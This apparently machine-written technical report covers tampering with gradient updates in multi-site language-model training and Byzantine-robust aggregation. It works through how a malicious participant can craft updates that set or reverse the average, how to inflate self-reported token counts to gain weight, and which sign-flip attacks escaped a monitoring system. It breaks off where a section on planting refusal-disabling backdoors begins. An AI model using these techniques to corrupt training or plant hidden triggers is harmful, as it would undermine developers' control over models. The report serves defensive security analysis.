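# Tampering with gradient traffic between training sites, and Byzantine-robust aggregation

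## How one training run is spread over several sites

When several data centers train one AI model together, they keep exchanging numerical updates and averaging them into a common set of weights. Anyone who can change, replay or delay those updates in transit may spoil the model or plant hidden behavior in it. A faulty chip can also send wrong updates, even without an attack. Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of rules for combining updates so that a few wrong ones cannot steer the result. The name comes from distributed computing, where a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything, through malice or a fault.

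### Gradients, replicas and the all-reduce

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts in steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and compute the gradient. The gradient has one number per weight, the rate at which the error would grow if that weight increased. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

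A modern model does not fit on one chip, and a single copy would take far too long to get through the training text, so engineers split both the model and the data. With tensor parallelism, they cut each layer across a tight group of chips. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes such a group as a rack of up to 72 GPUs joined at 1,800 gigabytes per second. With data parallelism, they make many full copies of the model, called replicas, and each replica computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the standard practice of synchronizing these gradients once per step. Since all replicas apply the same average, their weights stay identical. A site is one data center or campus in a run that spans several, and it usually holds many replicas. An update is whatever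 a replica or a site contributes to the shared weights.

An all-reduce leaves every participant with the sum or average of all the updates. *MSCCL++* (2025), a paper on communication software for GPUs, defines its two phases. First, a reduce-scatter adds up everyone's data and leaves each participant with a different slice of the total. An all-gather then gives every participant all the slices.

NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, often arranges the participants in a ring. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) gives an example with three participants, numbered 0, 1 and 2, that each split their gradient into chunks a, b and c. Participant 0 sends its chunk a to participant 1, which adds its own chunk a and passes the partial sum to participant 2. Participant 2 adds its own and has the finished total for a. Chunks b and c travel the same way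 at the same time from other starting points, so after two steps each participant holds one finished total. The participants then pass these totals around the ring in two more steps. With N participants, each of the two phases takes N−1 steps, and each participant sends 1/N of the data per step, for a total of 2(N−1)/N times the size of a full update.

In the first phase, the participants pass along running totals, so participant 2 never receives participant 0's gradient by itself. Any change to a partial sum in transit goes into the total that all of them apply. Many large runs use sharded variants of data parallelism, known as ZeRO and FSDP, in which each replica keeps only a slice of the gradients, weights and optimizer state. In these variants, the replicas reduce-scatter gradients in the first phase but gather weights in the second.

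Engineers can also split a model by depth. In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips holds the first layers, and each later group holds the layers that follow. Each stage sends its activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute from the text, to the next stage, which sends back gradients for those activations. *CrossPipe* (2025) plans schedules for this traffic between data centers, alone or combined with data parallelism, and *GeoPipe* (2025) reports a test on 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centers. Each message has one sender, and the next stage computes on the activations without averaging them, so there is nothing for an aggregation rule to combine.

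### DiLoCo: long stretches of local training

Conventional data parallelism needs an exchange every few hundred milliseconds, which is hard to sustain between distant sites. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, cut this to one exchange every few minutes by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps. Methods of this kind go by the name of low-communication training. One round of DiLoCo runs as follows:

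1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Site i trains on its own data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer (AdamW) and ends at its own weights, θᵢ.
3. The site computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, the difference between the weights it started from and those it reached.
4. The k sites average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to move θ. All sites receive the new θ and begin again.

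If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new shared weights would be the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, at a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9. With momentum, each round's average, good or bad, continues to move the weights in later rounds, though its effect shrinks by a tenth each round.

In their main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500. It reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting held-out text, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional data parallelism with the same compute and 500 times the communication. Going from 50 local steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, they tested only models of between 60 and 400 million parameters, and noted that the leading models of 2023 were about a thousand times larger.

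### Decoupled DiLoCo: sites that do not wait

DiLoCo lowers total traffic, but at each exchange the whole model crosses the network in one burst and every site waits for the slowest. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids the single burst by splitting the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) then removed the need for every site to wait for the slowest.

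In this design, each group of chips with its own copy of the model is a "learner", and a central program called the syncer holds the shared weights. The syncer runs on ordinary processors rather than accelerators. After every step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens (pieces of text) it has processed since its last synchronization. When a fragment is due to be synchronized, the syncer waits until at least K learners have reported; most of the experiments set K to 1. If there is time to spare, it waits for a further "grace window" so that more learners can join. It then pulls the fragment from the learners that reported, leaving the others out of that round, merges the copies, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to every learner. The learners keep training throughout and overwrite their copy of the fragment when the new one arrives.

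In the merge, the syncer weights each learner by its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, using counts the learner itself reports. For most of the model, the syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately, because the team found that pseudo-gradients from different learners are almost perpendicular, so a plain average of M of them shrinks by a factor of about √M. A learner that has been away too long copies weights and optimizer state directly from a healthy peer.

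Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports a simulation in which training across eight data centers required 0.84 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of bandwidth, against 198 Gb/s for conventional data parallelism. The simulation modeled a neural network with five billion parameters and estimated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time.

| Method, eight data centers | Steps of 1 second | Steps of 5 seconds |
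|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 198 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per value | 3.3 Gb/s | 0.68 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per value | 0.84 Gb/s | 0.17 Gb/s |

A rough calculation agrees with these figures. Five billion parameters at 16 bits make 80 gigabits, and in a ring of eight each data center sends 1.75 times that, or 140 gigabits per step. At 198 Gb/s this takes about 0.7 seconds, which fits within a one-second step if the chips compute while they send. Decoupled DiLoCo sends one of 24 fragments per step, about 5.8 gigabits, and allows two steps for it. At 3.3 Gb/s that takes 1.8 seconds. The method itself therefore cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 60, and the remaining factor of four in the headline figure comes from compressing the values to 4 bits. This compression appears to do little harm at the scale tested. In a model of two billion parameters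 it raised the validation loss by 0.09%, whereas compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

The team also did a real run over long distances. According to Douillard, eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. But the team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" in its paper, because the conventional run lacked the reserved bandwidth that a serious large-scale effort would have. The evidence on model quality goes up to nine billion parameters, where Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and data parallelism averaged 67.8.

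### What companies have built, and what they have trained

Companies have published more about the networks between their sites than about the models they trained over them, and Microsoft is the clearest example. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN, that links the Atlanta site to a sister site in Wisconsin and later to others. Microsoft says the network has 120,000 miles of fiber and that the company uses several sites because land and power are limited in any one place. The training it describes is conventional synchronous training across several states, in which all GPUs share their results and update the model at the same time, so one slow link leaves the other GPUs idle.

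No frontier model has been confirmed as trained across Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the technical companion piece, describes the design but names no model trained across them. Neither does the first announcement, in which Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft finished the first Wisconsin data center only in mid-2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* that the data center is now connected to the Atlanta site.

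Little is public about frontier models trained at several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, citing their developers, but notes that the distances between the data centers are not public, so they could be close together. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models partly on the first stage of Prometheus, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, but Prometheus is a set of buildings in New Albany, Ohio, which counts as a single site here. Google's run with 12 billion parameters is better documented than any of these, but the model is far smaller than a frontier model.

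Multi-site training also happens for reasons other than power. Three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained a prototype language model together because they could not pool their data. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the laboratories exchange their weights after each phase of training, average them and continue from the result. This is federated learning, from which DiLoCo derives.

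### A four-site example

The running example in this report is four sites training a dense model of one trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full update is 2 terabytes. Each site has 1 terabit per second of outbound capacity. Each site first combines the updates of its own replicas, so every average includes four updates.

The link has at least 200 times the capacity that Google's 12-billion-parameter run used. But Microsoft says GPUs inside a Fairwater building connect to each other at 800 Gb/s, so the whole site in the example has little more capacity to the outside than a single GPU has within the building.

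A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. According to NVIDIA, frontier developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some parameters for each token; DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. The arithmetic for updates barely changes, because the sites still have to exchange updates to all the parameters.

At 1 terabit per second, a site needs 16 seconds to send one full update. In a ring of four sites, each sends one and a half times that amount, 3 terabytes, which takes 24 seconds. Conventional data parallelism requires this transfer at every step, while DiLoCo can run 500 local steps between transfers. If each step lasted ten seconds, a site using DiLoCo would spend 24 seconds sending about every 83 minutes. If the sites instead cut the weights into 24 equal fragments and exchange one fragment per step, each site sends 125 gigabytes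 per step, which takes one second.

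## Who can alter an update, and where

An update sent from one site's accelerators to another's passes through software, network cards, switches and fiber, and different people have access to each. An attacker's options at any of these points depend largely on whether it holds the sites' authentication keys. The sender computes a short authentication tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

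### Two kinds of adversary

A network adversary controls the path between the sites but holds none of their keys. It can read, change, inject, drop, delay and replay messages. This model comes from Dolev and Yao (1983). *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* considers two users exchanging a secret over a line that a "saboteur" controls, and shows that the saboteur can still obtain the secret even if the encryption is unbreakable. In the simplest example, user A sends B a secret encrypted for B, and B confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for the sender named in the message and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with his own and forwards it, so B returns the secret in a form that the saboteur can read. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text prevents this attack. For the same reason, the tag on an update has to cover the sender's identity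 as well as the numbers.

In Dolev and Yao's model, the saboteur is also a legitimate user with his own key. Here, anyone who holds a key in a training run counts as a participant, so the network adversary has no key.

A Byzantine participant holds valid keys and can send anything. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected, but a traitor can tell different generals different things. Without signatures, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so one traitor requires at least four. If messages carry unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

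Sites can still agree on a bad value, however. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms only ensure that every processor uses the same ones. Similarly, a Byzantine site could sign a harmful update and send identical copies to the other three. To limit the damage, the sites need a robust way to combine what they receive, such as the majority vote that Lamport and colleagues used for attack-or-retreat decisions.

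According to *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, the Dolev-Yao adversary is much stronger than the one researchers usually assume for Byzantine agreement, because every message passes through it. In a training run, though, neither adversary includes the other, because the network adversary controls the traffic between sites but has no key, while a Byzantine participant has a key but doesn't control the traffic.

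### From the accelerator to the far site

The table follows one update along its path.

| Point | Access an attacker needs | What it can see and change | Which adversary it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory and host software | Code running inside the training job | The update itself, before the sender computes a tag | Byzantine participant |
| Network card | An account on the same machine, or control of the card | With an account, it can add packets; with the card, it can also read and change whatever the host has not protected | Byzantine participant if the card computes the tags, otherwise network adversary |
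| Switches inside the site | Control of a switch | All unprotected traffic | Network adversary |
| Site gateway | Control of the device that connects the site to the outside | All traffic in both directions, if protection ends there | Byzantine participant if it holds the keys, otherwise network adversary |
| Long-haul link | Access to the fiber or to equipment along it | All unprotected traffic; otherwise only its volume and timing | Network adversary |
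| Far site | Code running inside the training job there | Incoming updates after the check, and that site's own next update | Byzantine participant |

**Host software.** An attacker can reach the first point through an ordinary software package. The runtime, the software that executes a model's computations on the chips, accepts extensions from outside developers because no vendor can support every accelerator itself. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a malicious extension for one such runtime, ONNX Runtime. Without administrator rights, the extension could read and change gradients after the runtime computed them and before the optimizer used them. Five malware scanners did not flag it. Package signing would not have helped either, because a signature identifies the package but does not restrict what its code does to the gradients.

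The prototype is better evidence of access to gradients than of damage to a large model. Its main attack on model behavior also needed an accomplice to plant marked examples in the training data, and Rahaman and colleagues report results for that attack on image-recognition datasets. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, gives narrower access than ONNX Runtime, because code in the same process can reach gradients only through documented hooks.

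**Training software on the network.** PyTorch's communication layer is designed for networks where everyone is trusted. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, distributed with release 2.6.0, the distributed features are for internal communication only. For performance reasons, they have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checks, so anyone with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. The developers do not consider this a vulnerability and expect operators to isolate the network.

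In an unprotected run, an attacker on the network may be able to run its own code on a training machine instead of altering packets in transit. It could then change an update before the machine computes the authentication tag, which would make it a Byzantine participant rather than a network adversary. Authenticating the gradient traffic would not prevent this if the job's control connections were left open.

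**Network cards and switches.** In large clusters, updates often travel by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found the security mechanisms of the common RDMA standards inadequate against attackers in the network or on the connected machines, and demonstrated packet injection, unauthorized memory access and denial of service. Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses alongside the attack code, including predictable connection numbers, a fixed starting value for packet sequence numbers, and the absence of encryption and authentication. RDMA packets carry checksums, but these only catch accidental damage, because an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a forged packet.

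One remedy is to run RDMA inside IPsec, a protocol that encrypts and authenticates traffic between two machines. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) tested this combination in *NeVerMore*. It stopped the ReDMArk injection tool, but not a new attack by an ordinary user on one of the two machines. An RDMA packet identifies its destination connection but not its source connection. A user can therefore open a second connection to the same destination as the victim's, and the receiver cannot tell the user's packets from the victim's. IPsec does not prevent this because its keys belong to the pair of machines, so the network card authenticates the forged packets along with the genuine ones.

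The attacker still has to match a 24-bit sequence number, but Taranov and colleagues could try all 16.8 million values in 1.6 seconds. Sending all of them also returns the counter to its starting point, so the impersonated program does not detect the attack.

This attack was tested on storage traffic, not on a training run, and it requires an account on a machine whose users share a network card. A company that reserves whole machines for one job gives such an attacker much less opportunity than a shared cluster does. The result still matters for where to compute the tags, because a tag added by the network card authenticates the machine but not the program on it that produced the message.

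Researchers have proposed several fixes. Taranov and colleagues suggest adding the source connection number to every packet, which would require a change to the standard. sRDMA, an earlier proposal by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, builds authentication and encryption into RDMA. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, puts the defenses into programmable network hardware. The NeVerMore tests are four years old, and newer cards may behave differently, so an operator would have to test its own cards before relying on IPsec to separate users on the same machine.

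### What authentication rules out

The division between the two adversaries leads to an argument about what each defense is for. It has five premises:

1. Every update carries a tag that covers its contents, its sender and the step it belongs to.
2. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the sender's key.
3. Each site's key stays with that site.
4. Receivers discard every message that fails the check, and every message they have already accepted once.
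5. When an update is missing, the run waits for it or stops.

The first four premises imply that the named site sent every update a receiver accepts, and sent it for the current step. A network adversary can still drop or delay messages, but by the fifth premise this slows training without changing the weights. Wrong updates can therefore come only from the participants, so the sites need robust aggregation only against them.

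In 1982, Lamport and colleagues reasoned that if a broken communication line cannot forge a signed message, its failure has the same effect as removing the line. Anyone who has seen a valid signature can still send it again, so they recommended adding sequence numbers to repeated messages. For the same reason, the authentication tag on a gradient update must cover the training step.

Encrypting updates does not by itself stop an attacker from replacing them. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated learning experiment that simulated six clients on one computer, training a model of 2.2 million parameters to recognize ten kinds of driver behavior. When an attacker intercepted the clients' updates, accuracy fell to 10.4%, about what guessing would achieve, in a version without encryption in transit. It was 78.2% in a version that encrypted the largest values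 in each update. But the clients encrypt with a public key, so an attacker can also encrypt a false update. To detect such substitutions, the system uses consistency checks and tests the new model on clean data, discarding rounds in which the error jumps. The accuracy figures therefore do not show that encryption alone keeps false updates out.

Even when every premise holds, delaying traffic can do serious harm. In *LoRDMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent short bursts of traffic from a few compromised machines inside a cluster. The bursts overfilled a switch's queue, and the switch sent pause signals to its neighbors. The congestion spread backward until the network cards also slowed connections that shared no link with the bursts. On a cloud cluster, the attack cut the performance of NCCL's communication tests by 18% to 56%. Authentication does not prevent this attack, because the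 attacker forges nothing. These percentages were measured inside a data center, so they do not carry over to the link between two sites. Such a link is easier to block in one respect, because someone with access to the fiber can cut it.

The fifth premise is also a design choice, and some low-communication methods do not adopt it. In most of the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, the syncer proceeded once a single learner had reported. An attacker who withheld messages from selected sites in such a run would influence which sites' training data shaped the model, even though every update the syncer accepted was genuine. The claim that a network adversary can only deny or delay service therefore needs qualification unless the run waits for every learner.

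### Three tests of the argument

**A compromised gateway.** Under hop-by-hop authentication, each device along the path checks an update's tag and creates a new one for the next hop. An attacker who takes over the gateway at one of the four sites therefore has the use of a key that the other sites trust, and can alter an update and give it a valid tag, contrary to the third premise. To the other three sites, the whole site is then Byzantine, even if every machine behind the gateway is honest.

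The gateway can alter incoming traffic too. The honest machines behind it would then apply a different average than the other machines do, and their copy of the weights would drift from the shared one. With end-to-end authentication, the sending machine adds the tag and only the final receiver checks it, so the gateway has no usable key. It is then an ordinary network adversary, and the argument holds.

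Someone who steals a site's key can send updates in that site's name from anywhere that can reach the receivers. If the real site's update also arrives, the receivers have two different messages with valid tags for the same step, which is clear evidence that something is wrong. In Lamport and colleagues' Byzantine generals problem, the generals expose a traitor in the same way, by finding his signature on two conflicting orders. A thief who also controls the network path can block the real update, so the receivers never see the conflict.

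What a thief can do with a stolen key depends on whether the sites share one. If each site has its own key, the thief becomes one Byzantine participant out of four, which is the situation robust aggregation is meant for. If all four sites use the same key, the thief can impersonate any of them, and a thief who also controls the network path can replace every update in the average.

**Malicious middleware.** An extension like the one that Rahaman and colleagues built changes the update before the host computes the tag. Every check then succeeds, as it would with a faulty chip, because the site did send those numbers. These wrong updates come from participants, as the argument concluded, but robust aggregation may not catch them. Aggregation rules can bound the influence of a minority, but the sites in one run are likely to install the same software. A malicious package in that software would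 alter all four updates in the same way, leaving no honest majority to compare them with. The operator would have to control what runs on the hosts, or recompute updates on machines with different software.

### Public evidence of real cases

Researchers demonstrated all the attacks on updates and RDMA traffic described here on test clusters, in simulations or with prototype software, and none is a documented attack on a real training run. The nearest real incidents that Rahaman and colleagues cite are the XZ Utils backdoor and the compromise of LiteLLM, a package for developers who work with language models. In both, attackers got malicious code into software that other people install. These incidents are precedents for how an attacker might reach a training host, but Rahaman and colleagues don't present either as a case of altered training updates.

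A lack of public cases would be only weak evidence of safety, because this kind of tampering is hard to detect afterward. Taranov and Rothenberger list limited attack detection as one of ten weaknesses in RDMA, and Xing and colleagues note that RDMA systems cannot produce the audit trails a forensic investigation needs.

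## What one altered update does to the average

Most training runs average their updates, and a plain average doesn't limit how far one input can move the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every other weighted sum has the same weakness.

### One input can set the output

Suppose n participants send updates V₁, …, Vₙ, and a rule combines them into F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the weights λ are fixed and nonzero. In a plain average, each weight is 1/n. Participant n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U.

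1. The other participants contribute S = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁.
2. Participant n sends Vₙ = (U − S)/λₙ.
3. The rule multiplies this by λₙ, which gives U − S, and adds it to S. The result is U.

Adding honest participants only makes the required false update larger. A server could cancel that update by setting λₙ to zero, but Blanchard and colleagues note that the server would first have to know which participant is Byzantine. Their own rule, Krum, selects one update that lies close to its neighbors instead of summing them all.

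To set the average exactly, the attacker has to know S, and the proof assumes that it does. In a ring all-reduce, the attacker can learn part of S, because the last participant to add to a chunk receives the running total of all the others. A Byzantine site in a ring of four can therefore set one quarter of the average exactly. It has to estimate S for the other chunks, for example from its own honest gradient.

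If the three honest sites in the four-site running example all send g, the fourth can turn the average into −g by sending V₄ such that (3g + V₄)/4 = −g, which gives V₄ = −7g. This update is seven times as long as an honest one, so a limit on each update's norm (its length as a vector) would catch it. If the limit holds the site to the honest norm, the worst it can send is −g. The average is then (3g − g)/4 = g/2, which has the same direction as g but half the length. With f such sites out of n, the average is (n − 2f)/n times g, so two out of four would reduce the average to zero.

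The length limit works only on individual updates. An average of −g has the same length as g, so checking the average's length does not reveal the tampering. In a ring, no site receives another site's complete update, so sites cannot check the length of each other's updates.

Honest updates are never identical, which helps the attacker because it makes their mean shorter than a typical update. In Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, they were almost perpendicular. Three perpendicular updates of equal length have a mean, m, only 0.58 times as long as each of them. A fourth, altered update of −7m, about four times as long as an honest one, changes the average of all four to −m. An altered update only as long as an honest one can still cut the average to 0.32m.

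A norm limit also fails if participants can influence their own weight in the average, as learners in Decoupled DiLoCo can through the token counts they report. The weighting uses the count twice, so a learner that claimed ten times its true count would get 100 times the weight. Alongside three honest learners, it could send −g and turn the average into −0.94g.

### What the optimizer does with a wrong average

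Gradient clipping shrinks the averaged gradient to norm τ if its norm exceeds τ, without changing its direction. Reversing the average from g to −g leaves its norm the same, so clipping scales both equally, and halving it to g/2 makes it less likely to reach the threshold. If an attacker makes the average much larger, clipping shortens it, but the attacker still decides which way the model moves.

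If the gradient norm is infinite, the clipping factor becomes τ/∞, which is zero, and the step loses its entire gradient. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, when they injected hardware faults into the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used a single GPU, but point out that in a distributed run, extreme values from one replica could cause the work of thousands of devices to be lost for that step.

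Adam and its variant AdamW keep a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and move each weight in proportion to m/√v. With the usual settings, each new gradient makes up 10% of m and 0.1% of v. If the gradient averaged across sites has been g for a long time and is −g for one step, m falls to 0.9g − 0.1g = 0.8g, while v stays the same because squaring removes the sign, so Adam still moves the weight in the right direction. The shortfall fades over the following steps and adds up to two steps of lost progress. An attacker would have to reverse seven averages in a row to change the sign of m.

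If updates contained no noise, Adam would fully compensate for a constant average of g/2 instead of g, because m and √v would both halve. But each site's update also contains random noise from its own batch, and averaging four honest updates halves that noise. When one site flips the sign of its update, the signal in the average halves while the noise stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio then equals that of a single honest site, so three sites' worth of computing is wasted.

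Very large gradients can stall training with Adam. Without clipping, a single huge gradient moves the weights by at most about three times the normal step, but it also inflates v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which takes thousands of steps to recover. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, v became infinite and training stalled. With clipping, the loss jumped repeatedly but training continued. In their main tests, which targeted the most sensitive computations, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average.

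**The outer optimizer.** DiLoCo runs AdamW only inside each site, so AdamW cannot reduce a change made to a pseudo-gradient in transit. The outer optimizer scales and accumulates the averaged pseudo-gradients without normalizing them. At DiLoCo's learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9, each round's average moves the weights by 1.33 times its own length immediately and by another 5.67 times that length over later rounds.

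Replacing g with −g for one round therefore sets training back by about two rounds, unless later honest updates correct some of the damage. In the four-site example, with 500 local steps of ten seconds each, that is almost three hours of work at each site. Replacing g with g/2 sets training back by half a round. An operator who restores the old weights must also restore the outer optimizer's old momentum, because the momentum carries about four-fifths of the effect into later rounds.

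### Changes that reach every site and changes that reach only some

When someone alters an update in transit, the phase of the all-reduce determines whether the sites still agree. Suppose the four sites form a ring, 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 0, and the total for one chunk starts at site 0 and is complete at site 3.

An attacker on the link from site 1 to site 2 could change the partial sum during the reduce-scatter. Sites 2 and 3 would then add their shares to the altered sum, and all four sites would receive the same wrong total. The copies of the model would remain identical, so comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

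The same attacker could instead wait for the all-gather and change the finished total on its way to site 2. Site 2 then applies the wrong average, while sites 0, 1 and 3 apply the correct one. This corruption is inconsistent across sites, so comparing their copies of the model would expose it. If no one compares them, the error lasts, because later averages change every copy by roughly the same amount and don't close the gap. Site 2 also computes its later gradients on the wrong weights, so even its unaltered updates carry some of the error to the other sites.

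A software bug had this effect during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. According to *Training with Confidence* (2025), an error in gradient clipping made parts of the model diverge across GPUs without raising an exception. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in a presentation that the loss curve looked healthy. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it.

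Sharded data parallelism and Decoupled DiLoCo repair inconsistent copies automatically, because participants receive the weights themselves and the next correct transfer overwrites a wrong copy. Weintraub, Banner and Orda (2025), in *Distributed Training under Packet Loss*, calculated how far copies drift when each transfer fails independently with probability p and the receiver keeps its old weights. The expected squared gap between two copies settles at 2p/(1 + p) times the expected square of one step's change. At p = 10%, this factor is about 0.18.

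They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps while dropping gradient and weight transfers at random. Validation perplexity rose from 10.65 to 10.78 with 10% of transfers dropped and to 11.36 with 40% dropped. These results do not cover tampering, since an attacker can substitute any value instead of leaving an old one in place, or block every transfer to the same site.

Inconsistent failures also occur without an attacker. *Agora* measured both phases separately during a training run over the internet. The four participants that computed the averages usually received nearly all the data they needed. Delivery of the finished averages was much less reliable, most often because a node missed the slices from one of those four participants.

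A Byzantine participant can cause either kind of corruption without tampering with the network. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes gradient attacks, in which a participant submits a wrong gradient, from aggregation attacks, in which it returns a wrong average for the slice it was responsible for. It may send that wrong average to all the other participants or only to some.

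### Crude sabotage and slow degradation

The crudest attack is to insert an invalid number, which computers represent as NaN ("not a number"). Almost any calculation that uses NaN produces NaN again, so it soon spreads through the model and training halts. Extreme but valid numbers tend to make the loss jump.

Operators already have a routine for such events. *OPT* (2022) reports that when the loss diverged during the training of OPT-175B, Meta's language model, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and continued at a lower learning rate. Jiang and colleagues count 17 loss explosions in that run. A crude attack therefore wipes out the work done since the last checkpoint, and repeating it can hold up a run for as long as the attacker keeps access. Loss spikes also happen without sabotage, so an operator may blame the learning rate and leave the attacker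 with access.

Slow degradation is harder to recognize. If a run learns more slowly than expected, the cause could be the data, the learning rate or the model design. A developer that trains its largest model only once has no clean run to compare it with. Limiting the damage per step does not solve this because, as Gorbunov and colleagues note, attackers can get around the limit by spreading an attack over many steps.

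Ordinary bugs can cause serious training errors while the loss curve looks normal. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. In tests on five released models, the system found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that passed their convergence checks. In one case, the training software ran an all-reduce a second time on a gradient it had already summed, so some weights received eight times their proper gradient. In another, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values, but the loss looked normal.

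The convergence checks were lenient, however. They tested whether short runs followed the recipe and trained stably, but not whether the loss was reasonable. One run passed even though its loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. A developer who compared the loss with a forecast would have caught at least that problem.

### Tampering between pipeline stages

If the sites split the model by depth, an attacker on the link can change activations or the gradients sent back for them. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned existing models of up to seven billion parameters on a six-device pipeline. In a chosen share of the steps, they either flipped the sign of a stage's activations or replaced its gradients with random noise.

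When Lu and colleagues replaced gradients with noise in 70% of steps, perplexity rose at least sevenfold. On one dataset, the perplexity of a model with 350 million parameters rose from 29.8 to 2,128. With 30% of steps attacked, however, seven of the twelve attacked runs scored better than the clean runs. They suspect that their models overfitted the small training sets. If so, the clean scores are a poor baseline, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of mild attacks.

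In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) gave a clearer answer by training a 600-million-parameter model from scratch for 5,000 steps, using 16 stages with eight replicas each. Two of the eight workers at every stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers acted at any one time. The table gives the final validation loss without any defense.

| What the malicious workers sent | In place of activations | In place of gradients |
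|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Values with every sign flipped | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |

Sending zeros as activations destroyed the model. Its loss of 11.76 is about what a model would score by guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Flipping the signs of gradients did far less harm, probably for the same reason that the average is still g/2 when one site sends −g. A flipped gradient reverses the updates of all earlier stages in that replica, but the other replicas outweigh it when the run averages the updates for each stage.

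The sign flips were also the hardest to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues' monitoring system caught none of the workers that flipped gradient signs, whether they flipped all the signs or only 1%. The undefended loss in those runs was between 3.89 and 3.99, close enough to the clean result that an operator without a reference run could easily miss the difference.

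## Planting a backdoor through exchanged updates

A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular word, appears in its input. It is harder to notice than sabotage because the model otherwise performs normally and testers don't know which trigger to include. A backdoored model can therefore match an honestly trained one on every benchmark. In most recent experiments, the backdoor switches off a model's refusals. For example, the model declines a request for malware unless the request contains the trigger. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of normally refused requests that the model answers when the trigger is present.

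### Model replacement

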